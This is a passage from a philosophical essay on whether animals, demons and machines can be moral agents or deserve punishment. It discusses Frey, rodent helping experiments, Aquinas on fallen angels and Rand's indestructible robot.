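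So these executions are poor evidence that people believed pigs could do wrong, and even poorer evidence that pigs can. Some people also rejected the practice. In 1666 a church council in Protestant Bern reasoned that an ox had never received a law, could not sin by breaking one, and therefore "cannot be punished". It meant that hanging an ox, though possible, would not be punishment. In this argument, as in the one Hobbes had made about covenants fifteen years earlier, wrongdoing depends on having understood a message from somebody else. Both arguments leave open whether animals might have rules of their own.

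### Whether a being without language has interests

If the sow was not a wrongdoer, she was an innocent animal who died on the gallows. This is objectionable only if it matters what happens to a pig. The philosopher R. G. Frey argued in *Interests and Rights* (1980) that animals lack the interests that rights would have to protect, and his argument depends on their lack of language.

Frey separates two senses of "interest". Regular oiling is in a tractor's interest because it is good for the tractor, but nobody thinks that tractors have rights. Frey concludes that the interests that matter must consist in wanting something, and he argues that wanting involves believing. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible believes that his collection lacks one. On Frey's account, this means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A being without a language cannot believe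 that any sentence is true, so on this account it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires and no interests of this kind.

The weak point in Frey's account is the claim that we believe sentences. If a dog watches his owner put a ball in a drawer, then paws at that drawer and ignores the others, it is natural to say that he believes the ball is in there. A Spaniard and a Finn who saw the same thing would believe it too, but they would express it in different sentences, which suggests that their shared belief is about the ball and not about any sentence. The account also leads to a regress. If believing that it is raining means believing that the sentence "It is raining" is true, then this second belief must be about a longer sentence, and so on without end.

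A milder doubt about animal belief survives these objections. *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility* (Musschenga, 2015) discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that we have no practical alternative to explaining what dogs and frogs do in terms of beliefs and desires. Davidson nevertheless considered these explanations "far stronger than the observed behavior requires". A dog's behavior is unlikely to settle whether he believes that his ball is in the drawer or that the chewy thing is behind the wooden thing. This uncertainty is a reason to describe his desires carefully, but it hardly shows that he has none.

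Bentham had rejected this approach two centuries before Frey. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that the question is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" A pig can suffer when she is hanged without having an opinion about it. Frey did not deny that the higher animals feel pain, so his argument conflicts with Bentham's less than one might expect. Someone could hold that the sow had no interests in Frey's sense and still think it wrong to hurt her for no good reason. Desires matter more when the killing is painless. If a pig wants nothing from the future, killing her painlessly in her sleep frustrates no desire, and Bentham had no objection to eating animals.

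Human infants also lack language. Frey's account implies that a month-old baby has no beliefs, desires or interests, so if lacking these leaves us free to treat pigs as we like, it apparently leaves us free to treat babies the same way. Bentham made the comparison in the same footnote, remarking that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and better company. The reply that babies will learn to talk doesn't cover those who never will because of illness or severe disability, and few people think this makes it acceptable to hurt them.

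In *Vivisection, Morals and Medicine* (1983), Frey argued that anyone who defends experiments on animals by their benefits must be ready to consider experiments on humans whose quality of life is no higher than the animals'. Most readers will prefer to question his premises rather than accept this alarming conclusion. In the same year, Regan drew a different lesson from infants. He argued that if babies had no beliefs before they had words, they could never learn any words. A father who holds up a ball and says "ball" is relying on the baby to notice that the sound has something to do with the ball.

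None of this counts against the view that moral agency requires language. That view implies that neither infants nor the sow can do wrong, which is what most people already believe. To refute it, we would need an animal without language that acts well or badly in the sense that people do.

### Rats, chocolate and unconscious mice

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested whether a rat would free a trapped companion. They housed rats in pairs for two weeks. Then, for an hour a day over twelve days, they shut one rat from each pair in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let the other roam around it. Only the free rat could open the tube's door. Without training, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to open it and kept doing so. In control conditions, which included an empty tube and a tube with a toy rat inside, only 5 of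 40 did.

The researchers also gave each free rat two tubes to open, one holding its cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. A rat could have eaten all the chocolate before letting its companion out. The rats typically opened both tubes, and on average they left the other rat about one and a half chips.

Rats like company, so a rat that opens the door for a trapped companion may be seeking a playmate rather than acting out of kindness. Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by rearranging the arena so that the trapped rat came out into a separate space, and the free rats still opened the door. But those rats had already formed the habit when opening it did bring them company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014), in *Desire for Social Contact, Not Empathy, May Explain "Rescue" Behavior in Rats*, tested rats without this history. These rats did not readily learn to release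 a cagemate they could not then join, and they opened the door more readily once it brought the two together.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In *Rats Demonstrate Helping Behavior Toward a Soaked Conspecific*, Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in a pool of water, which rats dislike, and its cagemate could open a door to let the soaked rat out onto dry ground. The cagemates learned to open the door. When the pool had no water in it, they mostly did not open it, although doing so would have given them just as much company. Rats that had previously been in the water learned faster. Silberberg's group has contested this experiment too.

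In 2016 Bartal's group gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats stopped freeing their companions but still opened tubes to get chocolate. This suggests that a rat ordinarily opens the door partly because its companion's distress upsets it. It doesn't show whether the rat is concerned for its companion or only for itself, a question that also arises about people. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose account of young children's moral judgement Musschenga draws on, thinks we may help others out of a distinct emotion of sympathy, or because their suffering makes us suffer too. A woman who can't bear the sound of her neighbour crying might knock on the door, but she might also turn up the radio. The free rats could likewise have kept their distance by staying in the far corner of the arena, but most of them went to the tube.

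In 2025 three research groups reported that mice tend unconscious companions. In *Reviving-like Prosocial Behavior in Response to Unconscious or Dead Conspecifics in Rodents*, Wenjian Sun and colleagues put mice with an anaesthetised partner for 13 minutes. The mice spent about 47% of that time attending to the partner. They sniffed and groomed it, then bit at its mouth and pulled its tongue. In more than half of the cases they got the tongue out, which helped open the airway. When the researchers put a small plastic ball in the partner's mouth, the mice removed it about 80% of the time. Partners treated this way recovered sooner, and familiar partners received more of this treatment than strangers.

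In *A Neural Basis for Prosocial Behavior Toward Unresponsive Individuals*, Fangmiao Sun, Ye Emily Wu and Weizhe Hong linked similar grooming to cells in the medial amygdala, a brain region involved in social behaviour. Peng Cao and colleagues traced a connection from the tongue to the brain through which the licking and pulling seem to rouse the unconscious mouse.

A wish for company explains this behaviour less well than it explains opening a door, because an unconscious mouse offers little company. But the mice treated dead companions in much the same way, and laboratory mice have had little chance to learn what pulling a tongue achieves, so they may simply have an inborn response to a familiar body that has stopped moving. An inborn response can still involve caring, as it presumably does when a mother rushes to her crying baby. The experiments do not test whether any of these animals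 thinks it ought to help, or would think worse of another animal that did not.

### Whether animals have rules

The evidence about rules has to come from apes. Musschenga, borrowing from Hart's theory of law, holds that a group follows a rule, and does not merely have a habit, if its members react against violations and treat the rule as binding. Hart also required members to accept a violation as a good reason for criticism. Musschenga drops that requirement for animals, since they would need language to give reasons, but points out that humans also show disapproval without words, by scowling or growling at each other.

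Reactions from bystanders who have nothing to gain are the most telling. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues, whose theory Musschenga examines, consider how chimpanzee bystanders react when another chimpanzee attacks an infant. The bystanders may be responding only to the scream, or they may see the attack as something that should not happen. The researchers allow that chimpanzees might feel a kind of individual indignation, but they reserve moral norms for humans, who can be indignant together.

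Musschenga finds this too strict. Suppose a man is chatting with his neighbours when a stranger climbs over his garden fence, and only the man shouts at the intruder. The rule against climbing fences is still a rule of the neighbourhood if each neighbour would have shouted had it been their own fence, even if they do not share his outrage.

The point about fences is fair, but it makes it harder to distinguish a rule from many individuals each defending their own property. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues let chimpanzees deprive a thief of stolen food. They often did so when the food had been their own, but generally not when it had been stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative. So chimpanzees clearly mind having their own food stolen, but the study offers little evidence that they object to theft in general.

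### The moral subject

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral agents, which are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, which need not be. A moral subject is a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. This distinction makes it possible to credit animals with moral motives without holding them responsible. If a rat frees its companion because the companion's distress moves it, the rat could be a moral subject without being an agent.

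Many philosophers would say that nothing can be a moral subject without also being a moral agent. On their view, which Rowlands opposes, someone acts for a moral reason only if she is aware of the reason and controls whether she acts on it. Anyone who meets that standard is also responsible for what she does, and is therefore an agent.

Rowlands replies with a character called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels sad when he sees people suffer, and he helps them. He enjoys other people's happiness and gets them what they want when he can do so without hurting anybody. But he never asks himself whether these are the right feelings to have or the right things to do. Suppose that Marlow, an ideal judge of moral matters, examines Myshkin's feelings and actions and finds them all correct. Rowlands thinks it would then be odd to insist that Myshkin only seems to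 act morally. Myshkin has moral reasons, but they work through mental processes that he cannot inspect. Unlike Marlow, he does not understand why his actions are right.

This is convincing about motives. Most people know somebody who is kind without thinking about kindness, and it would be perverse to call her kindness an illusion. But we usually thank her and think well of her for it. If she gets credit for unreflective kindness, it is not obvious why the rat should not get credit too.

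### Human habit and animal kindness

Musschenga develops this difficulty. Much of what people do for one another is habit, done quickly and without deliberation. A man may hold the door for the person behind him while thinking about his lunch, for example. Animals' moral behaviour, if they have any, seems to work in the same way. Yet we hold people responsible for their habits, including bad ones such as interrupting, which raises the question of why we don't hold animals responsible for theirs.

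Musschenga defends the philosopher Bill Pollard's answer that we are responsible for a habit because we can intervene in it. His example is John, who always drives to work by the quickest route he knows, and sometimes takes it by mistake when he is going somewhere else. Then John meets a man who knows a faster route. He can now see that his reason for taking the old one no longer holds, and change his habit accordingly. Being able to deliberate about how he drives to work is enough to give John control over it, even if he doesn't deliberate every morning.

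Suppose that Myshkin always gives money to beggars and cannot reflect on this habit. One of the beggars, Pjotr, has made a small fortune by begging from the same people in different disguises. An ordinary person who learned this would sooner or later stop giving to Pjotr, but Myshkin would go on, because the sight of a beggar would still set off the habit. Musschenga concludes that animals are in the same position. They can hold back from doing something, as a dog does when it waits for permission to eat, but they cannot examine the reason behind a habit and find that it no longer applies. They are therefore not responsible, even if they are moral.

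Animals do respond to reasons in a weaker sense. Musschenga uses the philosopher Karen Jones's distinction between tracking reasons and responding to them as reasons. A bird that flies off at another bird's alarm call has tracked a reason to flee without knowing what a reason is. Only a creature that can think of something as a reason can ask whether it is a good one. The difference between the rat and the man holding the door seems to lie in this ability, though the boundary may be less sharp than Musschenga suggests, since children acquire the ability gradually.

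The argument depends on animals being unable to deliberate, and Musschenga says that all "non-linguistic animals" clearly lack this ability. If they lack it because they have no language, the argument relies on the language condition after all, which would seem to excuse Donald Lang before his sign language lessons as well. If they lack it for some other reason, their lack of language is not what excuses them. The second possibility better fits the cases of people who showed good practical judgement before anyone taught them to sign. A defender of the language condition would have to show that Lang could not have changed a habit after learning that it harmed somebody.

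### "Punishing Moral Animals"

Not everyone accepts that animals fall short of agency. The philosopher Eli Shupe considers what would follow if some of them do not, in *Punishing Moral Animals* (2021). In outline the argument runs:

1. Some animals are moral agents.
2. Some of these animals do wrong.
3. Wrongdoers deserve punishment.
4. So some animals deserve punishment.

Shupe argues that if some animals are moral agents, a believer in retribution should accept that some of them deserve punishment in some circumstances. Shupe does not set out to prove that any animals are moral agents.

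Rowlands and Musschenga can reject the argument at its first step. They hold that an animal may have moral motives but is not an agent, so its harmful acts are not wrongs for which it could deserve anything. The main attraction of calling animals moral subjects is probably that it lets us admire the rat without having to put the sow on trial.

Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who write about animal behaviour, cannot give this reply so easily, because they call animals moral agents, though only within their own communities. On their view, an animal could do wrong only by breaking the rules of its own community. A wolf that kills an elk breaks no rule of wolf society, and neither the sow nor her piglets had agreed to human rules. But a wolf that attacked a playmate in its own pack might be breaking a rule it understood, and for that wolf the second premise looks plausible.

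To count as a wrongdoer, an animal would have to act badly without an excuse. In Bartal's experiment, 7 of the 30 free rats never began opening the door regularly. Even if the other 23 deserve some credit, these seven may not have behaved badly. They may have been too frightened to go near the trapped rat's tube, or may never have worked out how the door opened. We accept fear and ignorance as excuses from people, and we can seldom rule them out in animals. Someone could therefore believe that some animals are moral agents and still doubt that we will ever identify an animal wrongdoer.

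Bentham would object to the third premise. He thought all punishment was an evil that only its good effects could justify, so on his view no wrongdoer of any species deserves to suffer. Defenders of the communicative view are more likely to join Rowlands in rejecting the first premise. They can object to the third more narrowly, on the ground that an animal unable to understand blame is not a proper target for punishment, but they probably would not count such an animal as a moral agent.

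One can also reverse the argument. If it is absurd that any animal deserves punishment, and wrongdoers do deserve it, then no animal does wrong, and presumably none is a moral agent. But part of the absurdity comes from picturing a sow in breeches. The original conclusion is only that some animals deserve punishment, and it doesn't follow that anyone should punish them. Punishment also requires authority. Shupe explores the idea that humans are best placed to punish animal wrongdoers, which is perhaps easiest to accept for a dog raised in a human family. It is much harder to say what would give us authority over wild chimpanzees, who have never been part of a human community. A retributivist could consistently hold that a chimpanzee deserves a punishment that nobody is entitled to inflict.

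### Training an animal and punishing it

Dog owners say they punish their animals, and psychologists use the word for any consequence that makes the behaviour before it less frequent. If a rat gets a shock whenever it presses a lever, and presses less often as a result, the shock was a punishment in this sense. This requires the rat to mind the shock and change its behaviour because of it, but not to see the shock as blame.

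Training an animal and punishing a person follow different rules. A trainer who wants to keep a dog off the sofa has to correct him at once, because a scolding the next day won't teach him to stay off it. A court can sentence a thief years after the theft because she can understand what the sentence is for. The trainer may also tempt the dog onto the sofa ten times in an afternoon to give him practice, but if the police tempted the thief to steal, we would call it entrapment. If a biscuit worked better than a scolding, the trainer would have no reason to scold, but someone who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment would not usually accept a reward in place of the thief's sentence, even if the reward worked better.

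Owners often feel sure that their dogs understand more than this, because the dogs look guilty. Alexandra Horowitz tested that impression in *Disambiguating the "Guilty Look"* (2009). Fourteen owners each told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. While they were gone, Horowitz sometimes gave the dog the treat. She then told the owners, sometimes falsely, whether their dog had obeyed. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten anything, and the look was most pronounced in obedient dogs scolded by mistake. Dogs may still sometimes feel guilt, but their faces in this experiment showed that they knew someone was angry, which a dog could know without any idea of having done wrong.

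Hanging the sow of Falaise could not train her, since it killed her, and there is no reason to think she could have understood it as blame. It did prevent her from eating another child. Dubois points out that French and Swiss authorities still have dogs put down for biting children, and people can think a dog too dangerous to keep without believing it did wrong.

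## Demons in medieval theology: wrongdoers punished without bodies

Medieval theologians believed that demons were angels who had sinned. In their view, a demon fully understands what it did but has no body, unlike the sow of Falaise, who could be physically hurt but almost certainly had no idea that she had done wrong.

In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), the Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas, who died in 1274, describes an angel as an intellect with a will. It has no organs or removable parts, so God cannot punish it as a court might punish a man by cutting off his hand. If such a being could do wrong, a moral agent would not need a living body.

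### How a mind without a body can sin

We usually explain wrongdoing by feelings or upbringing, as when we say that a man hit his brother because he was angry or stole because he grew up among thieves. Aristotle traced bad actions to ignorance, passion and bad habits. Tobias Hoffmann (2021), in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, points out that none of these would explain an angel's first sin. Medieval theologians believed that the angels began with excellent minds, no passions and no bad habits, and that some sinned anyway.

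In *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, Aquinas starts from the idea that to sin is to depart from a rule. If a craftsman's hand were the rule for engraving, he could never engrave badly. Only God's will is its own rule. Every other will can go wrong because it is subject to a standard outside itself, as a soldier's will is subject to his commanding officer's.

This shows that there is something for an angel to get wrong, but not how it would do so. An adulterer chooses something bad because passion or habit makes it look good to him at the time. An angel could not make that mistake. But one can also do wrong by choosing something good while ignoring the rule that governs it, as when someone prays without regard to the order the Church has laid down. This requires no passion or false belief, only a failure to consider what one ought to. Aquinas says the devil sinned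 this way, by wanting to reach complete happiness through his own power when he should have accepted it as a gift from God.

According to Aquinas, the devil's sin was pride, by which he means refusing to submit to a superior when submission is due. The devil did not want to be God's equal, since he knew that was impossible and he would have ceased to be himself, as a donkey would if it became a horse. Envy followed from pride, because anyone who wants to be uniquely excellent will resent excellence in others. Demons cannot be lustful or greedy for money, and we can call them angry only metaphorically.

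The argument does not depend on the example of wanting happiness without help, which many readers will not consider wrong. A bodiless mind that could communicate might also break a promise or take credit for another's idea, and it would not need a body to know that doing so was wrong.

It is harder to explain why the devil ignored the rule while other angels followed it. Hoffmann argues in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism* that, for Aquinas, nothing determined the choice in advance. Every angel acted for a reason, but we cannot fully explain why some acted for an inadequate one. Other medieval thinkers, including Henry of Ghent and many Franciscans, worried that tracing an evil will to faulty thinking would reduce wickedness to a mistake. If the devil overlooked God's rule as a driver overlooks a speed limit, eternal punishment seems excessive. Aquinas's account therefore requires the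 oversight to have been under the devil's control. The same question arises about human negligence, so it is not an objection to bodiless wrongdoers in particular.

Aquinas also denied that demons are wicked by nature. Slyness is no fault in a fox, because foxes are sly by nature. For the devil to be at fault, he must have started out good and had a real chance to stay good. *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241*, a translation of the university's records, shows that theologians there had already rejected the claims that the devil was evil from the beginning and that he never had the means to stay good.

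### Speech without words

Aquinas held that angels speak, though they have no voices and cannot make gestures. In *The Speech of the Angels*, question 107 of the *Summa*'s first part, he defines speaking to another as making known to them what one has in mind. A person's will and body both normally hide her thoughts from other people. She may prefer to keep them to herself, and even when she wants to share them, her body makes words or signs necessary. Only the will hides an angel's thoughts, so another angel knows them as soon as the first wants it to.

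One angel can tell another that it wants to learn something or intends to do something. Angels of lower rank can speak to those of higher rank, and demons speak to one another. Angels also speak to God to ask what He wants done or to express their admiration, although they cannot tell Him anything new.

Demons have no language, if language means a shared system of words or signs. Donald Lang had no such system either, but he could convey very little of whatever he knew about Earline Brown's death, while a demon can convey whatever it likes without learning any words. So if demons can do wrong, wrongdoing does not require such a system.

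Demons are a weak counterexample to the language condition, however. People who think a wrongdoer must be able to answer for the wrong require language because humans need words to understand accusations and reply. A demon can do both without words. Defenders of the condition could therefore extend it, with little loss, to cover any means of exchanging complex thoughts. The living embodiment condition can't be extended in the same way, because nothing about a demon serves the function of a body that can die.

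### How fire could hurt a spirit

In Matthew's Gospel, Christ speaks of an everlasting fire "prepared for the devil and his angels". Aquinas took this to be physical fire, so he had to explain how it could hurt demons, who have no flesh for it to damage.

Augustine, the North African bishop, had faced the same problem about eight centuries earlier. In book 21 of *The City of God*, he mentions the opinion of some learned men that demons have bodies made of thick, damp air. He says that air can be heated, since it scalds people at the baths. *Augustine and Aquinas on Demonic Possession* (2016) attributes the belief in airy bodies to Augustine himself, but in this chapter he declines to argue with anyone who thinks demons have no bodies. If they have none, he says, God will join them to the fire in some "wonderful and ineffable way", so that they feel pain from it without bringing it to life.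 He adds that we do not understand how our own spirits are joined to flesh either. This is a fair reply to the claim that such a union is impossible, but it does not explain how the union happens.

Some earlier writers avoided the difficulty by treating the fire as immaterial too. Michael Barbezat's *In a Corporeal Flame* (2013) identifies two views of hellfire before the thirteenth century. One was that the fire was physical, and the other was that the damned experienced it much as dreamers experience the images in a dream. Aquinas was committed to physical fire, so he could not accept the second view.

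Aquinas considers several explanations of how fire could make a spirit suffer in *Whether the separated soul can suffer from a bodily fire?*, which later editors took from one of his early works to help complete the unfinished *Summa*. The question concerns human souls between death and resurrection, but he applies his answer to demons as well. Some had said that a spirit suffers simply by seeing the fire. Aquinas objects that seeing something is not in itself harmful. Others had said that the spirit is terrified because it believes the fire can hurt it. Aquinas answers that the spirit would then suffer from its own false belief and not from the fire, and that beings as intelligent as demons would hardly make such a mistake. A third group said that the fire hurts spirits because God uses it as His instrument. Aquinas replies that an instrument must do something of its own, as a saw helps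 a carpenter build a house by cutting wood.

Aquinas's own answer is that the fire confines the spirit. A spirit can be in one place and not in another, and God gives the fire the power to keep it where it is. The fire then hurts the spirit by preventing it from acting "where it will and as it will". The demon is also tormented by seeing that the fire really is harmful in this respect. In *How Incorporeal Subsistent Spirits suffer from Corporeal Fire*, a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas adds that the spirit is humiliated by knowing that God has tied it to one of the lowest things in creation.

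Aquinas also believed that many demons would remain in the air, tempting people, until the Last Judgement. He argued that they still suffer wherever they go, because they know that confinement awaits them. He compared them to a bishop, who keeps his honour when he leaves his throne. In question 64 he states the general principle that a place punishes a spirit only by saddening its will. He says the demons in Luke's Gospel beg Christ not to send them into the abyss because they would lose the chance to harm people.

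On 10 December 1270, the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned thirteen propositions (Rik van Nieuwenhove, *The Condemnations of 1277*). The eighth was "That the soul separated after death does not suffer from corporal fire." It concerned human souls, and Aquinas had not asserted it. But a critic could say that he had come close, since a fire that only detains people does no more than a locked room could. Maria Evelina Malgieri has studied how John of Naples, an early fourteenth-century theologian, defended Aquinas against the suspicion that Tempier's condemnations covered his position.

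Other theologians tried to explain how fire could do more than confine a spirit. *Per virtutem divinam assistentem*, an article on medieval theories of bodies that cannot suffer, describes two of these attempts. Henry of Ghent held that God gives the soul a capacity to suffer from fire. Giles of Rome, whom John Duns Scotus followed, held that a physical thing can change a spirit in the way that an object changes the mind of someone who perceives it. Henry's theory makes the fire's heat largely irrelevant, since God could presumably have given souls a capacity to suffer from something harmless. Aquinas's theory at least relies on something we already understand, that confinement is unpleasant.

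### The pain of loss and the pain of sense

Fire is only part of a demon's punishment. In question 87 of the second part of the *Summa*, Aquinas distinguishes the pain of loss from the pain of sense. The pain of loss is losing God, and it corresponds to the serious sinner's turning away from God. The sinner also turns towards some lesser thing and values it too much, and the pain of sense, which is suffering from created things such as fire, corresponds to this. Aquinas calls the pain of loss infinite, because God is an infinite good, and the pain of sense finite.

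In *That Sins are punished also by the experience of something Painful*, another chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas gives a practical reason why God inflicts pain on sinners as well as the loss of Him: "No one is afraid to lose what he does not desire to gain." Fear of burning may persuade a man who never cared about God to give up a profitable sin when fear of losing God would not.

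That remark seems hard to apply to the demons, who have rejected God and might be glad to be rid of Him. Aquinas answers that they still desire happiness by nature but reject the only source of it. They are a little like a man who cuts off his family out of pride and is then lonely at Christmas, even though he would still refuse an invitation.

The name "pain of sense" is misleading for demons, which have no senses. The fire hurts a demon by thwarting its will, not by making it feel heat. The loss of happiness hurts it in the same way, so for a demon the two pains have different causes but are the same kind of suffering.

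### Whether a thwarted will is in pain

Aquinas holds that demons have sorrow, though not as we do. Sorrow, fear and joy in the ordinary sense are passions, which require bodily organs, but he thinks the words also name simple acts of the will. In this second sense, sorrow is "the resistance of the will to what is, or to what is not". Demons have this sorrow because they wish that the saved were damned. They can also have joy, provided it is about something else.

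The definition covers too much. Suppose a woman posts a letter that she very much wants her friend to receive, and it falls behind a sorting machine. Her will is frustrated, but she won't suffer unless she finds out. Aquinas can easily add that the sufferer must know, because demons know that they are not getting what they want. But a person can also know that a wish has failed and feel little, as someone might who would rather it had not rained in Lisbon yesterday.

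Augustine offers a better argument for pain without a body. In an earlier chapter of Book XXI, he maintains that even bodily pain belongs to the soul. A man who burns his hand feels the pain there, but the hand itself doesn't feel it, since a corpse's hand feels nothing. The soul can also be in pain when the body is safe, and desire becomes pain whenever people fail to get what they want or lose it. This fits human experience, since exclusion and loss can make people miserable without injuring them.

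But Augustine's argument shows only that a mind can suffer without an injury. Everyone we have ever seen grieve had a body, so the argument doesn't show that a mind can suffer without one. William James's theory of emotion also counts against Augustine. James thought that without the tears, the sobs and the ache in the chest, nothing would be left of grief except a cold judgement that something was regrettable. If he was right, Aquinas's demons judge that their situation is bad and would change it if they could, but they do not feel bad.

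James's theory is controversial and may be wrong. Even if it is right, it does not follow that demons cannot be punished. Confinement is still a burden in Hart's sense, and it sets back everything the demon is trying to do. It also meets Aquinas's test for punishment, which is that it goes against the will.

### Punishing a wrongdoer that cannot reform

Demons are fallen angels, and Aquinas thinks they can never repent because of how angels think, not because their sin was too terrible to forgive. Humans think step by step, so they can always reconsider, like someone who decides to buy a house and changes her mind on discovering damp. An angel grasps everything relevant at once, much as we grasp that a whole is greater than its part. It is free to choose either way, but once it has chosen, it never changes its mind. God's mercy is available to those who repent, but demons regret only being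 punished, not the sin itself.

This part of the account is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the devil sinned by failing to consider God's rule. If an angel can fail to consider something once, it is unclear why it could not consider it later and think again. The third-century theologian Origen had held that every created will except that of Christ's soul can turn towards good or evil. Aquinas rejected this mainly on theological grounds. If it were true, he argued, the saints in heaven could never be sure of staying there, and Scripture would be wrong about everlasting punishment.

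But if demons really cannot change, punishing them will not reform them or persuade them to behave better. It might still deter other people. Aquinas observes that we do not hang a thief to improve him, and he says that the thought of hell keeps some people from sinning. After the Last Judgement, however, on his account, everyone is permanently in heaven or hell, so the punishment continues with nobody left to deter. Confinement could keep the demons from harming anyone, but it would not have to hurt them.

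The remaining justification for punishing demons is retribution. For Aquinas, a sinner has indulged his will more than he should, and justice requires that he undergo something against his will to restore the balance. This account fits demons well, because both their sin and their suffering are in the will alone. A sinner deserves punishment for as long as the disorder lasts, and since a demon never stops willing evil, its punishment never ends. Bentham would have regarded this eternal punishment as suffering for no purpose.

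It also seems unfair to go on punishing someone for a state of mind he cannot change. Hoffmann reports that medieval thinkers generally agreed that moral responsibility requires having had alternatives. The devil had alternatives when he first chose. Similarly, we may blame a man who cannot drive his injured neighbour to hospital because he threw his car keys into the sea, provided he knew he might need them. This comparison leaves open whether a single choice could ever justify endless punishment.

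Demons raise a sharper difficulty for the communicative view of punishment and for Macnamara's account of blame. According to Aquinas, demons know they deserve their confinement, so in one sense they understand it as blame. But Macnamara requires a responsible agent to be capable of guilt, and a demon seems never to have had an opportunity to feel any, since it had nothing to feel guilty about before its sin and could not repent afterwards. Someone who still finds the devil blameworthy will conclude that a wrongdoer must understand a moral demand but need not be able to respond to it with remorse. Macnamara could reply that the angel had the capacity for guilt until it destroyed that capacity by sinning.

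### Conceivable demons and possible ones

A reader who does not believe in demons can treat all this as a thought experiment, as medieval theologians did to some extent. They thought only revelation could show whether angels had sinned, but they considered whether angels could sin a philosophical question. In a review of Hoffmann's book, Nicholas Ogle describes angels as a way of studying rational freedom without material constraints.

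Aquinas's account seems reasonably coherent, apart from the puzzle about why the devil cannot reconsider. A being knows a rule, can follow it, breaks it for its own advantage, and can later be punished by having its plans thwarted. None of these steps refers to a body, and there is no obvious contradiction in a being without one going through them all. So being biologically alive is probably not part of what "wrongdoer" means.

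But something can be conceivable without being possible. Antoine Arnauld made this point in 1641 against René Descartes, who had argued that his mind could exist without his body because he could clearly conceive of one without the other. Someone who has not studied much geometry, Arnauld said, can clearly conceive of a right-angled triangle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, but it does not follow that the theorem could be false of such a triangle. Similarly, thinking or wanting may depend on a living body for reasons we cannot discover by examining our concepts. Aristotle would have found the devil's fall absurd for a different reason, as Hoffmann notes. He thought beings without matter were eternal and unchanging, which would leave them no opportunity to go wrong.

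Demons are a counterexample to the claim that every moral agent has a living body only if they are possible. But even if they are impossible, they make the claim harder to assert without an argument, because its defender has to say which part of Aquinas's story could not happen without a body. The obvious candidate is desire. Anyone who thinks, as Ayn Rand did, that values need a life at stake will deny that a demon could care about happiness or mind losing it, because a demon cannot die.

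## Ayn Rand's indestructible robot: whether values need a life that can be lost

In *The Objectivist Ethics*, an essay based on a 1961 lecture, Rand (1964) asks readers to imagine a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage, destroy or change. She writes that it would have "nothing to gain or to lose" and could not regard anything as good or bad for itself. She concludes that it could have no interests, goals or values.

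If she is right, a moral agent that cannot die, whether a machine or one of Aquinas's demons, would value nothing. It would then have no reason to keep or break a promise, and it is hard to see what anyone could blame it for. Rand was writing about the basis of ethics rather than about blame. She argued that ethics rests on the fact that living things must act in certain ways or die, and from this she derived a morality of self-interest that few academic philosophers accept. One can reject that morality and still accept her claim about the robot, and writers who do not rely on her have since made similar claims about real machines.

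### The argument in steps

Rand defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep". On this definition nothing is simply valuable, because it has to be valuable to somebody and for some purpose. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can be a value only for an entity that acts to gain or keep it.
2. An entity can act to gain or keep something only if it faces an alternative, so that the outcome makes a difference to it.
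3. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it.
4. So only living things can have values.

Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* lays out a longer version of the argument, which concludes that a living thing values only its own life for its own sake. To reach that conclusion, Huemer has to supply a premise that Rand leaves unstated, that living things pursue nothing else for its own sake. This is hard to believe, since parents run into burning houses to save their children. But the question about moral agency depends only on the four steps above and the assumption that a moral agent must have values.

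In Rand's sense, even a plant has values, such as water and sunlight. An amoeba's functions also have a goal, though she does not mean a conscious purpose. Animals have values too, but she thinks they cannot choose them, and in her view morality begins with choice. So being alive is at most necessary for moral agency, and the sow of Falaise would still not be a moral agent.

The weakest step is the claim that only living things face the alternative of existing or not. Rand defends it by saying that matter changes its form but can never cease to exist, whereas an organism that stops acting dies. This compares the matter in nonliving things with whole organisms. When a man dies, his chemical elements remain, as Rand herself says, just as the bronze remains when someone melts down a statue. The man and the statue have both ceased to exist even though their matter has not, and a robot can cease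 to exist in the same way.

The man still differs from the statue in that he has to keep breathing and eating to stay in existence, while the statue only has to be left alone. But some machines are more like the man. A drone hovering over a lake must keep its rotors turning, or it will fall in and be ruined.

### Nozick's objections

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who shared much of Rand's politics, examined her reasoning in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). One of his objections was that something can be necessary for having values without being a value itself. For example, people have to be in debt to enjoy paying off their debts, but they don't therefore value being in debt. Check Your Premises, the Ayn Rand Society's blog, quotes an encyclopedia entry that credits him with a more direct objection to the robot example: it assumes that something without a life cannot be harmed,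 which is what Rand had to prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) develops this by arguing that the robot shows only that a thing nobody can harm has no values. Real robots break, and a broken robot can't do its job, so on this view real robots can "quite straightforwardly" have values. But being unable to do a job isn't enough to show that a thing has values. When a bread knife goes blunt, it cuts badly, yet nothing bad has happened *to* the knife. This objection is also a problem for Rand, because one might say the same about a wilting tulip.

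The robot also differs from us in too many ways. It is not alive, nothing can hurt it, and nothing can affect it at all. Seeing a red light changes a person, if only by giving her a memory, so a robot that nothing could change could not see, learn or make decisions. That inability alone would explain why it had no values. A better test would use a robot that could learn but could not be hurt.

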